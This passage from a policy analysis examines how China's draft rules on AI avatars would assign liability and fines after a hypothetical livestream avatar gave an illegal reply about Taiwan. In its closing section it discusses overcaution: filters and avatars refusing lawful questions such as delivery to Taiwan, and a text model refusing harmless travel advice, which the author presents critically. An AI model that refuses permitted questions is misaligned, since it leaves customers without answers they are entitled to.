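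Inspectors can then ask for records. Huang cites Articles 15, 17 and 23 as requiring companies to keep logs and assist with inspections. The logs could protect a company as well as incriminate it. Instructions to answer anything that kept viewers watching would count against the brand, and the avatar company's conduct would be much harder to defend if it had ignored three earlier complaints about the same answer.

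### Who answers for the reply

The law professor Chen Bing thinks the draft makes "whoever actually controls" the digital human ultimately responsible, which he sees as a way to stop providers and users from passing the blame. The detailed summaries by Huang, Ma and Duan and colleagues do not mention such a rule, and Chen does not cite an article for it, so it is probably his interpretation of how the duties fit together.

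The principle works well when one party chose the words. If the brand's staff had typed the sentence into the script box, the brand would be responsible. If a performer had spoken it through the figure, the performer and whoever was directing the show would be responsible. But no one chose the reply about Taiwan, and several companies each controlled part of what led to it.

| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
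|---|---|---|
| Brand | Whether the avatar took open questions, and when to end the stream | The model's wording |
| Avatar company | The filters, the default instructions and the figure | The viewer's question and the model's training |
| Model firm | The model's training | How others used the model in the stream |
| Platform | The broadcast and the brand's account | The reply before it went out |

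The avatar company had the most control over this reply, because its filters could have stopped the sentence before the avatar spoke. Under Chen's principle, the company should bear final responsibility unless the brand had switched the filters off. The model firm was less directly connected to the broadcast, but a regulator could reasonably blame it if the model gave secessionist answers to every customer.

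The draft's duties go further than this principle suggests. If Duan and colleagues are right that users must review content just as providers do, the brand couldn't satisfy an inspector just by showing that it had no access to the model, because the inspector could ask why nobody at the brand was watching. The platform would also be liable for leaving the stream up, even though it never controlled the avatar.

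Chen's word "finally" may reconcile the two readings. The CAC could punish each company for its own failure, and the companies could then use their contracts to shift the loss to whichever of them had real control. That would be fair, but it would work only if the brand's contract lets it recover the money.

In *AI虚拟人带货 谁来为消费者的信任负责？*, a Securities Times commentary on avatar advertising, Guo 郭 (2026) argues for a simpler rule, that advertisers, operators and platforms should each be liable according to their actual conduct and legal duties. This rule is closer to the duties reported in the draft than Chen's principle is. It also fits the no-fault defence in the Administrative Penalty Law, because an inspector could find that a company had met all its duties even though its avatar said something illegal.

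Experts interviewed in CCTV News's *AI数字人"亲测有效"？虚拟医生带货卖药，责任谁来担？* (2026) want regulators to be able to trace who made an avatar, wrote its script, ran the account, bought the traffic, sold the product and profited. In the cosmetics stream, it is clear who did most of these things, but not who wrote the script. The list also omits the model's developer, who may be best placed to explain the reply.

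Criminal liability is a more remote prospect for all four companies' staff, since inciting secession requires intent.

### The fines under Article 24

Ma's summary of Article 24 gives the same ranges of fines as the human-like AI rules. An offender is fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and has its service suspended only if it refuses to correct the breach or the circumstances are serious. If the avatar company fixed its filter the same night and the CAC did not consider the circumstances serious, nobody would pay a fine under the draft.

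The CAC might well call the case serious. The summaries don't define "serious", but a large audience, a delay in ending the stream or an earlier warning would make that finding easier. If the CAC fined the brand, the avatar company and the platform separately under Article 24, the fines would total between 30,000 and 300,000 yuan. The rule against fining someone twice for one act would not prevent this, because each company would be fined for its own breach.

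The higher band of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan applies to violations that endanger people's life or health and have harmful consequences. Mondaq mentions fines of up to 200,000 yuan without this condition, so a brand could think any serious breach risks a fine that large. A statement about Taiwan's status does not by itself endanger anyone's life or health, so it could reach the higher band only in an unusual case, for example if the avatar also urged viewers to attack someone and they did.

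The CAC would need the State Council's approval to fine political speech more heavily under the draft. The 2021 State Council notice on fines in departmental rules allows the higher band for harm to life, health or financial security, but not for harm to national security.

#### The much larger fines in the Cybersecurity Law

The CAC can already fine a careless platform more than the draft allows, under the amended Cybersecurity Law. Since 1 January 2026, a network operator that fails to deal with banned content has faced the fines in the right-hand column.

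| Seriousness | The draft, Art. 24 | Amended Cybersecurity Law |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | No fine | Possible fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
| Highest band | 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, for harm to life or health | 2 million to 10 million yuan, for especially serious effects or consequences |

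The amendment raised the maximum fine for this breach from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan, which is 100 times the most that the draft could normally impose for political content. Directly responsible managers can also be fined up to 1 million yuan.

These fines apply when an operator finds banned content among its users' posts and fails to act on it. If the platform cut the stream at 9.15, kept a record and reported the incident, it would have complied with this part of the law, even if 40,000 people had heard the reply. If its moderators noticed the reply at 9.15 but let the stream continue until 10.00 because sales were good, the platform could face the higher bands. The avatar company could be fined on the same basis, because it is probably a network operator too and the brand is its user.

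The brand's position is different, because the Cybersecurity Law leaves the punishment for publishing banned content to other laws and regulations. These include the Ministry of Public Security's 1997 rules on internet security, which the State Council approved. Those rules ban content such as incitement to split the country, and the police can fine an organisation up to 15,000 yuan for spreading it.

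If penalties in higher law override Article 24, as they override the fines in the human-like AI rules, the brand could argue that the lower limit of 15,000 yuan applies to its broadcast. Officials could avoid this by punishing the brand for failing to monitor the stream, a duty the draft would impose. They could also decide that closing the brand's account was enough.

The fine over Fang Taozi's contact lens advertisement would fall within the draft's ordinary range of fines. It was about a quarter of the advertised price of a 60-second advertisement featuring an AI drama heroine, which CCTV News reported as 258,000 yuan.

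Fines are also slow. Fang Taozi's advertisement ran from 3 to 5 August, and the regulator opened its case on 11 August and issued the fine on 13 November, according to Qianlong. A platform can end a stream in seconds and an avatar company can withdraw a figure the same night, so a brand that depends on evening sales would lose sales long before any fine.

### The burden on small firms

Ma objects that the draft takes a "one-size-fits-all" approach. Large platforms already have moderation teams and software, while a small company would have to build or buy them. He points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places heavier duties on larger platforms, and suggests that people who use avatars for personal creative projects should have lighter duties than commercial providers.

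One of the main attractions of an avatar is that it can sell day and night. Having a human reviewer watch it for all 168 hours of the week would take 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. That is more than a third of the cosmetics brand's staff, but a negligible share of a large platform's.

Part of the reply is that the draft scales its staffing and technology requirements to the size of the business, as Digital Policy Alert and Ma report. A brand with twelve employees could reasonably argue that it is enough to have one trained person on duty during the evening stream and to take no open questions overnight. But the summaries do not mention a similar adjustment for contracts, logs, complaint channels or algorithm filing. Nor do they give the minimum amount of review required, which is what a small company most needs to know.

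Small brands could also share the cost. If the avatar company had one reviewer watching 20 streams at once, each stream would need about a fifth of a full-time employee, though the reviewer would be more likely to miss a sentence. Sharing would also make brands more dependent on large avatar companies, because a new provider with three customers couldn't spread the cost as widely.

Other Chinese rules offer models for lighter treatment of small services. The human-like AI rules tie some security assessments to user numbers, though even a small service must do one at launch. The April rules on AI ethics review may offer more practical help. Duan and colleagues explain that small companies without their own ethics committee can turn to outside service centres. A similar centre for avatars could test filters or provide model contracts.

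A company's size is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. Fang Taozi built her large following within 30 days of her debut. CCTV's reporter found an app that charged 48 yuan a week for making avatar sales videos. Within minutes, it produced a figure in medical clothing selling medicinal plasters, although advertising law forbids using medical staff in this way. An exemption for small providers would have covered the kind of tool that most needed a filter.

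Chen's proposal deals with this better because it would sort avatars by use, depth of interaction and reach. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading would need a licence and continuous auditing. Entertainment and basic customer service would mostly receive guidance and checks after the fact. The cosmetics avatar would presumably get the lighter treatment, whichever company ran it. But an avatar in a low-risk use can still say something high-risk, as the reply about Taiwan shows, so Chen's system would need a separate way to handle open-ended conversation.

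Small firms would have some protection under general law. The Administrative Penalty Law bars punishment for a minor breach that does no harm and is corrected in time. It also lets officials waive punishment for a first offender who caused slight harm and corrected the breach promptly. These provisions may not help the brand, because officials seldom treat content about secession as a minor matter.

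### Blocking more than the law asks

A viewer can lawfully ask whether the brand delivers to Taiwan or whether a lipstick is halal, but either question could trigger a cautious filter. Beijing's draft standard makes this more likely because its description of what to filter is ambiguous. The sensible reading is that companies must remove illegal or undesirable content on political, religious and ethnic subjects, but a hurried engineer could read it as an instruction to remove the subjects altogether.

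The brand also has a financial reason to be cautious. If answering a question about Taiwan earns it an average profit of half a yuan, and an illegal answer would cost it 100,000 yuan, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of an illegal answer is below one in 200,000. Even if the brand expected a fine of only 15,000 yuan, the chance would have to be below one in 30,000. No published test has shown a sales avatar to be nearly that reliable, so a brand that considered only money would block the subject.

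This calculation overstates the effect of Article 24, because a first breach in ordinary circumstances brings no fine and a careful company has a defence. The risk of suspension is a stronger reason to overblock. If the avatar company earns 2,000 yuan a month from each of its 300 avatars, a week's suspension of the whole service would cost it about 140,000 yuan, more than the highest fine it would normally face under the draft. The Cybersecurity Law's fines add to the pressure on platforms, which have more to lose and no particular interest in what one brand's avatar says.

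None of the reported penalties applies to a company that refuses to answer lawful questions. The draft would require complaint channels, and Mondaq also mentions appeals. But a viewer who got no answer about delivery would be more likely to leave than to appeal, and the brand may never learn that it lost a customer.

Complaints could even increase the blocking. Ma worries about how the draft's duty to suspend services would interact with the Civil Code, which requires a platform that receives an infringement complaint to forward it to the user and take necessary measures. The user can then respond. The summaries describe no such chance to respond before an avatar company suspends a figure over a significant risk. A rival could keep asking the cosmetics avatar about Taiwan until it gave a bad answer, then report the clip, and the avatar might be suspended before the brand could explain.

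There is little direct evidence of how often commercial avatars refuse harmless questions. The closest evidence comes from text models. DeepSeek, for example, refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. That refusal came before the draft existed, so avatars would probably refuse some harmless questions even without it. The draft would probably lead brands and agencies to do the same with their avatars. They have less legal expertise than the companies that build models and are less able to tell a lawful answer from an unlawful one.

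They also have an easier option than fine-tuning a filter. The cosmetics brand could turn off open questions and have the avatar choose from 200 recorded answers about shades, prices and delivery. For Taiwan, it could record one approved sentence that calls the island part of China and gives the delivery time. This would make another reply like the one at 9.14 almost impossible, and it would cost much less than employing reviewers.
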